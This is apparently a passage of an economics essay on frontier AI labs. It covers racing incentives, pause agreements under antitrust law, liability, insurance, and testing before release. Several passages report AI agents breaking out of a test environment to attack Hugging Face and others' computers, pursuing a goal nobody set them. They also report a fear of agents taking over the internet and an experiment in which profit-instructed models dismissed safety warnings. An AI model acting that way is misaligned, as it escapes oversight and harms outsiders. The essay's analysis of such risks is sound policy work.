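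A smaller example shows why knowing the rival's plans is not enough. Two labs compete for a prize of 100. At equal pace their odds are even, but a lab that alone goes fast wins 90% of the time. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both are careful, 11% if one goes fast and 20% if both do, and a disaster costs each lab 200. If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 46. The other results follow in the same way, with Lab A's payoff first:

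| | Lab B is careful | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 46, 46 | −12, 68 |
| **Lab A goes fast** | 68, −12 | 10, 10 |

A gains by going fast whatever B does. If B goes slow, A gets 68 instead of 46, and if B goes fast, A gets 10 instead of −12. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 10, although both would have got 46 by going slow. Each lab goes fast even with full information, including its rival's plan. In the example of the three plants, by contrast, a firm that learned its rivals' final plans would have known whether to build.

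A strong enough fear of disaster can stop this. Going fast adds 40 percentage points to a lab's chance of the prize, a gain worth 40, and 9 points to the chance of disaster. A lab therefore gains by going fast unless its own loss from a disaster would exceed 40/0.09, or about 444. Few companies can lose more than four times what they hope to win, because bankruptcy limits their losses. Outsiders' losses have no such limit. If outsiders would lose 2,000 in a disaster, their expected harm is 40 when both labs are careful and 400 when both go fast. If both labs are careful instead of fast, the two labs together gain 72 and everyone else gains 360.

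The labs also meet again with each generation of models, which gives them a way to punish each other. Suppose each threatens to go fast for good as soon as the other does, and gives the next round a weight w compared with the present one. Staying careful is the better choice if

46/(1 − w) ≥ 68 + 10w/(1 − w),

which means that w must be at least 0.38. That isn't a demanding condition for an ordinary business. But the threat is useless against a lab that can hide its speed, or one that expects the next model to settle the race.

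### From a weaker pledge to a request for law

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company reasoned that stopping alone would help nobody while its competitors pressed ahead. This resembles the behavior of the strongest team in the race model, which takes care in proportion to its lead when capabilities are public.

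*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company had in mind a pause by several well-resourced labs in more than one country, with agreed rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

The labs' employees took up the idea the following month. On 28 July, 1,134 of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if needed, but did not call for a slowdown itself. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI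 and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. Signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's models had shown in the attack on Hugging Face how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had set them. He feared that a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed independent evaluators inside each lab,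 then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, so researchers could have done little useful work during a pause. By 2026 they could learn a great deal from the models they had. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

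Competitors mostly agreed, at least in public. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for pacing and promised evaluators of his own, while Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* relates. Zuckerberg did not join them. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins, in the account of The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

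Agreement on the principle did not produce a common pace. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November. These releases do not show that Google skipped any precautions. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had by then adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

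The gap between 14 days and 60 fits the two-lab example if the lab prefers mutual care but is at a disadvantage when careful alone. It fits equally well if the lab wanted to look careful while giving up little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, which suggests investors were untroubled. They may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or liked the prospect of rules that would also bind competitors.

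### Competition law

Competition law initially treats labs that agree to release less like any other rivals that agree to sell less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, and these usually include agreements between competitors to limit output.

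Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, developers test each model for dangerous capabilities. If one fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange this, and the legal risk differs a good deal between them:

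| Arrangement | What the labs commit to | Legal risk according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to test, notify and pause | Considerable, as a limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Easier to defend, but still risky |
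| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that orders the pause | None |

Promises to notify each other, check each other and punish a breach would make a pause between labs effective, but also legally dangerous, because they are good evidence of an agreement between competitors. The labs could not rely on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more sympathetic where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation, with damages at three times the loss, may deter labs even from agreements that a court would eventually uphold.

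*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that the labs could discuss joint limits on pace. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Both may be right, because they had different tasks in mind. A lab can admit evaluators or publish its safety methods on its own, and others can copy it, but a shared limit on pace needs an agreement or a law.

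Felstead suggests that the American competition authorities could issue guidance on safety agreements. He considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, and thinks any special permission should be narrow enough that the labs cannot use it for ordinary collusion.

### Who gains from a slower race

Collusion is a reasonable worry because the labs would profit from an agreement whether or not it was honest. In the two-lab example, mutual care raises each lab's expected payoff from 10 to 46. If the labs also use their meetings to keep prices up, and the prize grows from 100 to 140, each lab's expected payoff rises to 66. Of that total gain of 56, 36 comes from avoiding disasters and 20 from charging customers more. A lab's enthusiasm for the agreement does not show which of these it cares about more.

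Uniform slowing also tends to preserve the existing order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but points out that his company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that expensive rules would strangle new companies. Others noticed the timing. Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before its June statement, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026)

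Amodei answered in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions protect start-ups, but they are less help to a company that has grown past the threshold and still trails the leaders, since it needs to move faster than they do to catch up. A waiting period that applied only to models ahead of the existing frontier would suit such a company better, but it would also let followers close the gap, which the leaders might not accept for long.

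The danger remains real despite these objections. When a cartel limits something harmful, the public gains from the limit even while paying too much for the product. The critics have shown that the labs should not write the terms alone. An agreement that restricts dangerous training but leaves prices, customers and computing capacity to competition would be easier to justify than one that fixes how much each lab may sell.

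### Verification and foreign rivals

An agreement must also make cheating unprofitable. In the two-lab example, a lab that breaks a promise of mutual care gets 68 instead of 46, a gain of 22. If its rival is certain to find out, a penalty just above 22 is enough. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must exceed 44. If the chance is 10%, it must exceed 220, which is more than the prize.

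Detection is hard because the important work takes place inside computers. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks like one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express compares the problem with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missiles, which satellites could count.

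Computing power is the closest equivalent to a missile in arms control, because an inspector can measure chips and electricity. In the November essay, however, Amodei preferred thresholds based on what models can do, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. Labs would have to stop training or deploying models that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. But they rely on tests rather than on something outsiders can count, so people inside the labs would need to check how the companies ran those tests.

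An American agreement would not bind rivals abroad. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. In September he had hoped to gain an extra year or two, but American labs could not slow down by that much without losing their entire lead unless Chinese labs slowed too. Chinese labs might slow, since some of them learn from American models. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to hold them back. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and leaves more room for caution.

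Export controls may make the third of Amodei's steps, an agreement with China, harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader sometimes pauses while the follower rushes to overtake it. In the model, this pattern ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when it is short of chips. Giving Chinese researchers evidence about accidents might therefore do more for an agreement than depriving them of hardware, although chip controls could still gain time if no agreement came.

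### Losing independent experiments

Hayek defended competition as a way of discovering things, and his argument applies to safety too. Nobody knows which methods will keep advanced AI under control, so having several labs try different ones has some value. Altman said he hoped other companies would learn from OpenAI's approaches and propose their own. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread by competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

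thezvi objects that Anthropic can set this example most effectively only by staying near the front, which encourages everyone to build powerful AI sooner. Amodei admits the tension but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. Whether the improvements in safety outweigh the extra speed depends on how good the best current practices are, and the two men disagree about exactly that.

A shared speed limit need not end such experiments, because it could fix how long labs wait and leave them free to decide how to use the time. A shared safety standard is more dangerous. If it relies on a test that models have learned to recognise, all the labs will make the same mistake, as Dobb feared separate firms would. Independent experiments are worth protecting only while their failures stay small and mainly harm those who ran them. The Hugging Face attack let other labs learn from a failure that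 did little economic damage, but OpenAI's agents broke into someone else's computers.

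## Can profit be kept if harm is priced?

Coordinating the pace takes some decisions away from each lab. A less intrusive proposal, which economists have developed over the past century, is to charge firms for the harm they cause and otherwise leave them alone. If a lab has to pay the full expected cost of its harm, it can keep its profit objective and its autonomy, because the most profitable choice will also be the best one for everyone else.

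### Pigou's remedy

The idea comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. His *The Economics of Welfare* distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which also includes what other people gain or lose. Investors put their money where the private product is highest, which serves the public only when the two products are equal. External costs can make them differ, and so can the terms of a contract. For example, a tenant farmer near the end of his lease may take so much out of the soil that the yield stays low for years, because he keeps the extra crop and the landlord gets back the exhausted field.

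Pigou thought the state could remove the difference by "extraordinary encouragements" or "extraordinary restraints" on investment (quoted in Perlego's *Pigouvian Tax*). The obvious forms are bounties and taxes. Kaplow and Shavell's *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) gives the modern rule, which is to charge the firm an amount equal to the harm. The firm then weighs that charge against the cost of avoiding the harm, which it knows better than any official.

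Lange used the same difference to argue for socialism. A private employer counts only the sacrifices he has to pay for, so he can leave his workers' health and safety out of his accounts, whereas a socialist economy could count everything. Lange conceded that taxes and subsidies could remove some of this waste under capitalism, but he expected socialism to remove more. If charges could remove all of it, this argument for changing who owns the firm would no longer hold.

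The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* predicts that profit will defeat a lab's principles whenever the two conflict, and does not regret this. It argues that capitalism has made people free and prosperous by encouraging risk-taking, but that companies pay for harm to others only when forced to. It therefore calls for liability rules that put investors' money at stake, and gives little weight to executives' good intentions.

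### A $5 trillion disaster

Suppose a release is worth $30 billion to society if nothing goes wrong. The lab keeps $10 billion of this as profit, and users and others get the rest. A disaster would cost $5 trillion, but the lab has only $400 billion to lose. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected harm is $50 billion, so the release leaves society $20 billion worse off on average. The lab's expected loss is 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion, so it expects to come out $6 billion ahead.

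| Who decides | Gain from release | Loss in a disaster | Releases if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $30bn | $5,000bn | 0.6% |
| A lab that can lose only what it has | $10bn | $400bn | 2.5% |
| A lab that pays for all the harm | $10bn | $5,000bn | 0.2% |
| A lab that pays for all the harm and receives a $20bn bounty | $30bn | $5,000bn | 0.6% |

If the chance of harm is between 0.6% and 2.5%, the lab releases a model that society should refuse. Making the lab pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. At a 0.4% chance, society would gain $10 billion from the release, but the lab would hold the model back because it would pay for all the harm while earning only a third of the benefit. Charging for harm makes the profitable choice the right one only if the lab is also paid for the good it does, so Pigou's full remedy would add a $20 billion bounty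 for the other two-thirds. Hardly anyone proposes to pay AI companies that much per model, and an overcautious lab may well be the lesser evil.

Pricing harm also works only if victims can trace the harm to a lab, the lab can pay, someone survives to collect compensation, and someone estimates the chance of disaster.

### Tracing the harm

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, American law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. The law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" and applies strict liability to them, so whoever undertakes them pays for the damage even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil wants the same rule for AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he criticizes current American law for requiring victims to prove negligence. Negligence is hard to prove while nobody has settled what a careful AI developer does.

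Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault, but they still have to prove causation. Someone hit by rubble from blasting can usually find out who was responsible, but a hospital may never learn whether the attacker who broke into its computers used an AI model, or which one. If the attacker used three models and could have succeeded with a textbook, a court can only guess how much each contributed.

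In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California faced a similar difficulty. The claimant's mother had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy, and decades later nobody could tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed the claimant to seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Such a rule would at least make the AI industry pay. But if there were five labs of equal size, a lab that prevented $1 billion of harm would save only $200 million, and its rivals would save the rest. Better records of who used which model would give each lab a stronger incentive to prevent harm, although an attacker can avoid them by running an open model on his own machine.

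### When the lab cannot pay

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the damages a court awards. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Companies in this position take on too many dangerous projects and take too little care with them. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

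The legal rule affects how much care such a company takes. Suppose the lab's model has a 2% chance of causing the disaster, and another round of testing, costing $6 billion, would halve that chance. The test is worthwhile for society because it prevents $50 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, the test cuts the lab's expected loss by only $4 billion, so the lab skips it and releases the model for an expected gain of $2 billion. Under a negligence rule that requires the test, a lab that has done it owes nothing if the disaster happens. Testing then removes the lab's entire $8 billion expected loss, so the lab runs the test.

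This is why Shavell considers the problem less pronounced under negligence. Strict liability can lead a lab that cannot pay in full to test less than it would under negligence. But negligence allows a careful lab to release a model that nobody should release. The tested model still has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, and releasing it costs society $26 billion on average, including the test. The lab releases it anyway and expects to make $4 billion.

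Compulsory insurance is one way to address the problem that labs have too few assets to pay for a disaster. A lab that could never pay $5 trillion afterward might be able to pay a $50 billion premium beforehand. If releasing a model would earn it only $10 billion, it would decide not to release. Few labs would buy this insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses they could otherwise leave to their victims. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who insures himself for $100,000 spends 70% of his premium on such losses. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a proposal by Weil to require labs to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

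Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful a lab is and charge careful labs less. Otherwise, it may reduce safety. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $200 million of its own and a compulsory policy for $1 billion. The company may economise on inspections and training because the insurer will pay for an accident either way, whereas without the policy it would have its own $200 million at risk. The Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently for fear of this effect. An insurer can easily check whether a lab has installed security equipment, but would find it much harder to judge whether the staff take a strange test result seriously.

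A government could instead let only companies with large assets operate. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that this may exclude some companies that ought to be allowed to, because a company may be able to pay for the harm it can expect to cause but not for the worst harm it could cause.

Insurers have so far offered very little cover relative to the possible losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from faulty chatbots. But late that year AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. OpenAI's own cover for new AI risks reportedly came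 to $300 million at most, or 0.006% of the disaster in the example. An insurer can absorb many separate losses of $300 million, but it is far more exposed to a single fault in a popular model that produces thousands of claims at once.

The nuclear industry met the same obstacle in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current law, the operator of each American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all reactor operators contribute afterwards, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses. Because the operators share the cost of a large accident, each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

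Five labs worth $400 billion each could raise at most $2 trillion after the disaster in the example, even if the disaster left their value intact. The state would have to find the other $3 trillion. If it promises this money for free, it subsidises dangerous releases. To keep Pigou's incentive, it would have to charge for its share of the cover, which at a 1% chance of disaster comes to $30 billion a release. Officials would then have to judge whether 1% was the right estimate.

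### Charging for near misses

After some disasters, there might be no courts or nobody to compensate. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes collecting punitive damages earlier, when a company causes an accident that is small enough for a court to handle but points to a much larger danger. The damages would reflect the larger danger as well.

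Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $5 billion. A court can make the lab bear that expected harm by adding $100 billion in punitive damages to the $1 billion in compensation for the accident, since the lab has a 5% chance of having to pay it. The lab can afford $100 billion, but if the chance of disaster is 1%, the punitive damages have to be $1 trillion, which it cannot pay. American courts would probably refuse awards far smaller than that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court expected few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation to be constitutional, and $100 billion is a hundred times the compensation here.

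Weil acknowledges that labs might prevent the warning accidents without doing much to reduce the catastrophic danger. In the example, a lab that cuts the chance of the small accident from 5% to 1% reduces its expected punitive damages from $5 billion to $1 billion without making the disaster any less likely. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic danger. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, since keeping AI agents inside their test environment guards against both small and large escapes, but a chatbot's bad advice about a tax return probably would not.

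Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the harm that frontier AI imposes on outsiders. He has the better case for frauds and break-ins, where a lab can pay and victims can sue. But he worries most about the largest harms, and for those his scheme needs damages awards that courts are unlikely to make.

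### A price or a limit

Instead of pricing harm, a government could limit it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which works better. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result with either, because for every amount of harm there is a price that leads the firm to choose it. But regulators do not know the firm's costs exactly. A limit then fixes the amount of harm while leaving the cost of meeting it uncertain, whereas a price fixes the cost of preventing the last unit of harm and lets the total amount vary.

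Suppose a regulator wants six months of testing before a release and believes that the sixth month costs the lab $5 billion and is worth $5 billion to the public. The regulator can order six months of testing, or charge the lab $5 billion for each month it tests short of a year. The lab's true costs are $2 billion a month higher or lower than the regulator thinks, with equal probability, and each extra month costs $1 billion more than the one before. Under the order, the lab tests for six months either way. Under the charge, it tests for four months if its costs are high and eight if they are low.

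Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of the price over the limit:

Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how fast the cost of an extra month of testing rises, b is how fast its benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, which is 4 in the example. If b is 0.25, the price is better by $1.5 billion, because the lab saves money when testing is expensive and the public loses little. If b is 4, the limit is better by $6 billion, because under the price the lab skips the fifth and sixth months when testing is expensive, and those months are very valuable.

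Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to provide them may be wasteful, but if the authorities only offer a price, they may get too few planes. He also thought setting quantities worked better than setting prices where production needs close coordination, because a shortage of one type of ball bearing can leave whole factories idle. He was therefore pessimistic about using Lange's and Lerner's prices to control industrial output in the short run, but not about using them for food crops.

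Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it affects a price and a limit equally. Not knowing how dangerous AI is therefore isn't, by itself, a reason to prefer a limit. The case for a limit requires harm to rise steeply past some point. This could well be true of AI, since a model that cannot quite plan an attack on a power grid does little damage, while a slightly better one could do a great deal.

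It also matters whether anyone knows where that point is. Suppose the $5 trillion disaster is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 steps in capability. For a regulator who has to set the rule in advance, each further step adds $50 billion to the expected harm. Someone who knew the danger point would see the harm jump there, but the harm the regulator expects rises in a straight line, which favours a flat price. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price did several times better than a limit for greenhouse gases. The same comparison of slopes was critical to that result.

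Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman compared a limit only with a charge at a flat rate. A government could instead publish a schedule of charges that rise with the harm. A limit is also a schedule, with no charge up to the permitted amount and a prohibitive one above it, but this schedule will seldom match the actual harm. If the harm is uncertain, they say, the charge should equal the expected harm. The firm will then minimise the sum of its precaution costs and the expected harm. A benevolent dictator who knew the firm's costs would minimise the same sum, so no limit can do better.

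The proof assumes that the harm is unrelated to the cost of preventing it. This is reasonable for smoke, because its effect on lungs has little to do with the price of filters. In AI, the capability that makes a model dangerous often also makes it valuable, and therefore expensive to hold back. Kaplow and Shavell say that an adjusted charge would still beat a limit, but the regulator would have to know how value and danger are related. A flat price does worse here, because labs would choose to pay it for their most valuable models, which may be the ones that most need further testing.

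When several firms create a harm together, the right charge for each also depends on what the others do, which no firm knows when it decides. Kaplow and Shavell think charges keep their advantage in practice. But if the danger depends on how far the whole industry has advanced, pricing brings back the secondary uncertainty that Dobb's managers faced.

### Whose estimate?

Suppose honest experts put the chance of the $5 trillion disaster between 0.1% and 5%. The right charge for the release then ranges from $5 billion to $250 billion. At the lowest estimate, the lab pays the charge and still keeps $5 billion, and society gains $25 billion on average. At the highest, the release would cost society $220 billion on average, and no lab would pay the charge.

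Taking an average settles less than one might hope. If the regulator gives the 5% estimate a weight w and the 0.1% estimate the rest, the release is worthwhile when

0.1(1 − w) + 5w < 0.6,

which means that w must be below about 10%. The answer thus depends on whether the pessimists deserve a weight of 8% or 12%, and no record of past disasters exists to tell the regulator which. This is uncertainty in Knight's sense. Kaplow and Shavell's proof takes the probabilities as given, so it cannot settle what the charge should be. The charge should arguably also include the value of what people could learn by waiting.

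Liability after the event requires no official estimate of the chance of disaster, because the court only has to measure the damage. The lab relies on its own estimate when deciding whether to release a model. It probably knows the model best, but its managers make that estimate with $10 billion at stake. If the lab had to pay for all the harm, it should refuse to release the model when the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A manager who would otherwise have estimated 0.3% need only come to believe the chance is 0.1% to justify the release.

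In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) tested whether a profit objective changes how language models judge signs of danger. Eight models each played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and read three documents, each containing an ambiguous warning and an expert's reassurance. In one document, workplace incidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold. One set of instructions gave no objective. Another made profitability the primary objective but warned against missing material risks. A third added the costs of both kinds of mistake. Each model was tested 50 times on every combination of document and instructions, for a total of 3,600 trials. Three language models, one of which was also among the eight tested, judged whether each answer had accepted the reassurance.

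The plain profit instruction raised the share of answers that dismissed the warning by 6.8 percentage points, and the version that listed the costs raised it by 5.4 points. Recommendations to tell the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5% under the plain instruction and to 66.0% when the costs were listed. The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning. Without an objective, they gave a financial argument for raising the alarm in 56.0% of it, for example that liability would cost far more than an investigation. Pigou's remedy relies on this kind of argument, but under the plain profit instruction its share fell to 46.1%, while financial arguments for dismissing the warning rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

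These averages hide large differences between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the warnings 20.7 points more often under the plain profit instruction, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two others barely changed. Goals other than profit had similar effects. In a follow-up with four models, instructions to maximise efficiency or growth each produced a shift of 9.7 points, compared with 8.3 for profit and 0.6 for an instruction about safety alone. A publicly owned lab told to grow quickly might therefore get similar advice from its models.

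The experiment had no human subjects, so it does not show how a profit objective affects managers. Language models learn from what people write and may have picked up the habits of business prose. Managers also have careers and legal duties, and may remember the last accident. Even among the models, more dismissals do not necessarily mean more mistakes, because So deliberately chose warnings that a competent reviewer could judge either way. The psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 review of research on motivated reasoning provides better evidence about people. She found that people who want to reach a particular conclusion tend to reason their way towards it while believing they are objective. This is a good reason to distrust a lab's own estimate of the odds, but it does not show how much a regulator should correct that estimate.

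## Releasing a model when its danger is unknown

If experts cannot agree on how dangerous a model is, the lab can delay the release and collect more evidence. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the lab can learn in that time and how hard a mistake would be to undo.

### What a lab can take back

A lab that discovers a danger after releasing a model can withdraw it only if the lab has kept control of the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. If the lab keeps the weights on its own computers and only lets customers send requests, it can switch the model off within hours. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the lab cannot recall the copies.

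Switching off a hosted model does not undo what people have already done with it, and may no longer be practical after a year or two. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Harm can also appear late, so early months without incident are weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a car. Faulty brakes start failing soon after the cars reach the road, but a model may answer customers harmlessly for months before somebody finds the request that brings out a dangerous skill.

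Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI companies can rely on this, because some possible accidents would be irreversible or global.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when it makes sense to develop a wilderness. Suppose a valley seems slightly more valuable as a reservoir than in its natural state. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor flooding it. But a survey next year may show that the valley is worth far more in its natural state than anyone thought. Because flooding is irreversible, the government can use the survey to decide only if it waits. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, even for someone who does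 not mind risk. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck had already pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that most investments, like Dobb's blast furnace, are hard to undo, but that firms can often delay them while they wait for news about prices and costs. A profit-driven firm has good reason to hesitate before it builds a data centre, because it is risking its own money. When a lab decides whether to release a model, it has already spent that money, and any irreversible loss from the release would fall mainly on outsiders. Outsiders therefore get most of the benefit of waiting, while the lab bears much of the burden, including the loss of customers to rivals.

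### To test or to release

Take again the release that is worth $30 billion to society, of which the lab keeps $10 billion. A disaster would cost $5 trillion, and the lab can lose at most $400 billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it has a 5% chance of causing the disaster. Otherwise it is harmless. One more test would reveal whether it is dangerous, but the delay would make the release worth $5 billion less to society and $4 billion less to the lab.

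| Expected gain, in billions of dollars | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Society, if the model is harmless (90%) | 30 | 25 |
| Society, if it is dangerous (10%) | −220 | 0 |
| **Society, on average** | **5** | **22.5** |
| The lab, if the model is harmless (90%) | 10 | 6 |
| The lab, if it is dangerous (10%) | −10 | 0 |
| **The lab, on average** | **8** | **5.4** |

Releasing the model immediately would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since society gains $5 billion on average. Testing first would add $17.5 billion to that gain, because the information is worth $22 billion to society and the delay costs it $4.5 billion. But the lab does better by releasing now. It would hold the model back if it knew the model was dangerous, because it would then expect to lose $10 billion by releasing it. However, finding out saves the lab only $1 billion on average, and the delay costs it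 $3.6 billion.

With these amounts, society should want the test whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2%, but the lab will pay for it only above 29%. A lab that had to pay for all the harm would test, since releasing the model immediately would cost it $15 billion on average, but no lab could pay for a $5 trillion disaster. An agreement on pace would also help, because if rivals waited too and the delay cost the lab less than about $1.1 billion, testing would be the more profitable choice.

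Real tests are less reliable than this one. If a test misses a share m of dangerous models but never flags a harmless one, society gains 22.5(1 − m) billion dollars by testing first. This is better than releasing at once if the test catches more than about 22% of dangerous models. If nothing is caught, as in a pause without any research, the delay in this example leaves society $5 billion worse off than an immediate release.

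Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar two-step decision. The first step is to choose between releasing the model immediately and trying it in a "sandbox", a restricted setting. If there is a trial, the second step is to use its results to decide whether to sell the model or withdraw it. They find that taxes on harm fall short of the best outcome because people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what a developer expects. In another version of the paper, they conclude that compulsory testing is not enough by itself, but that combining it with liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap.

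### What people learn only from use

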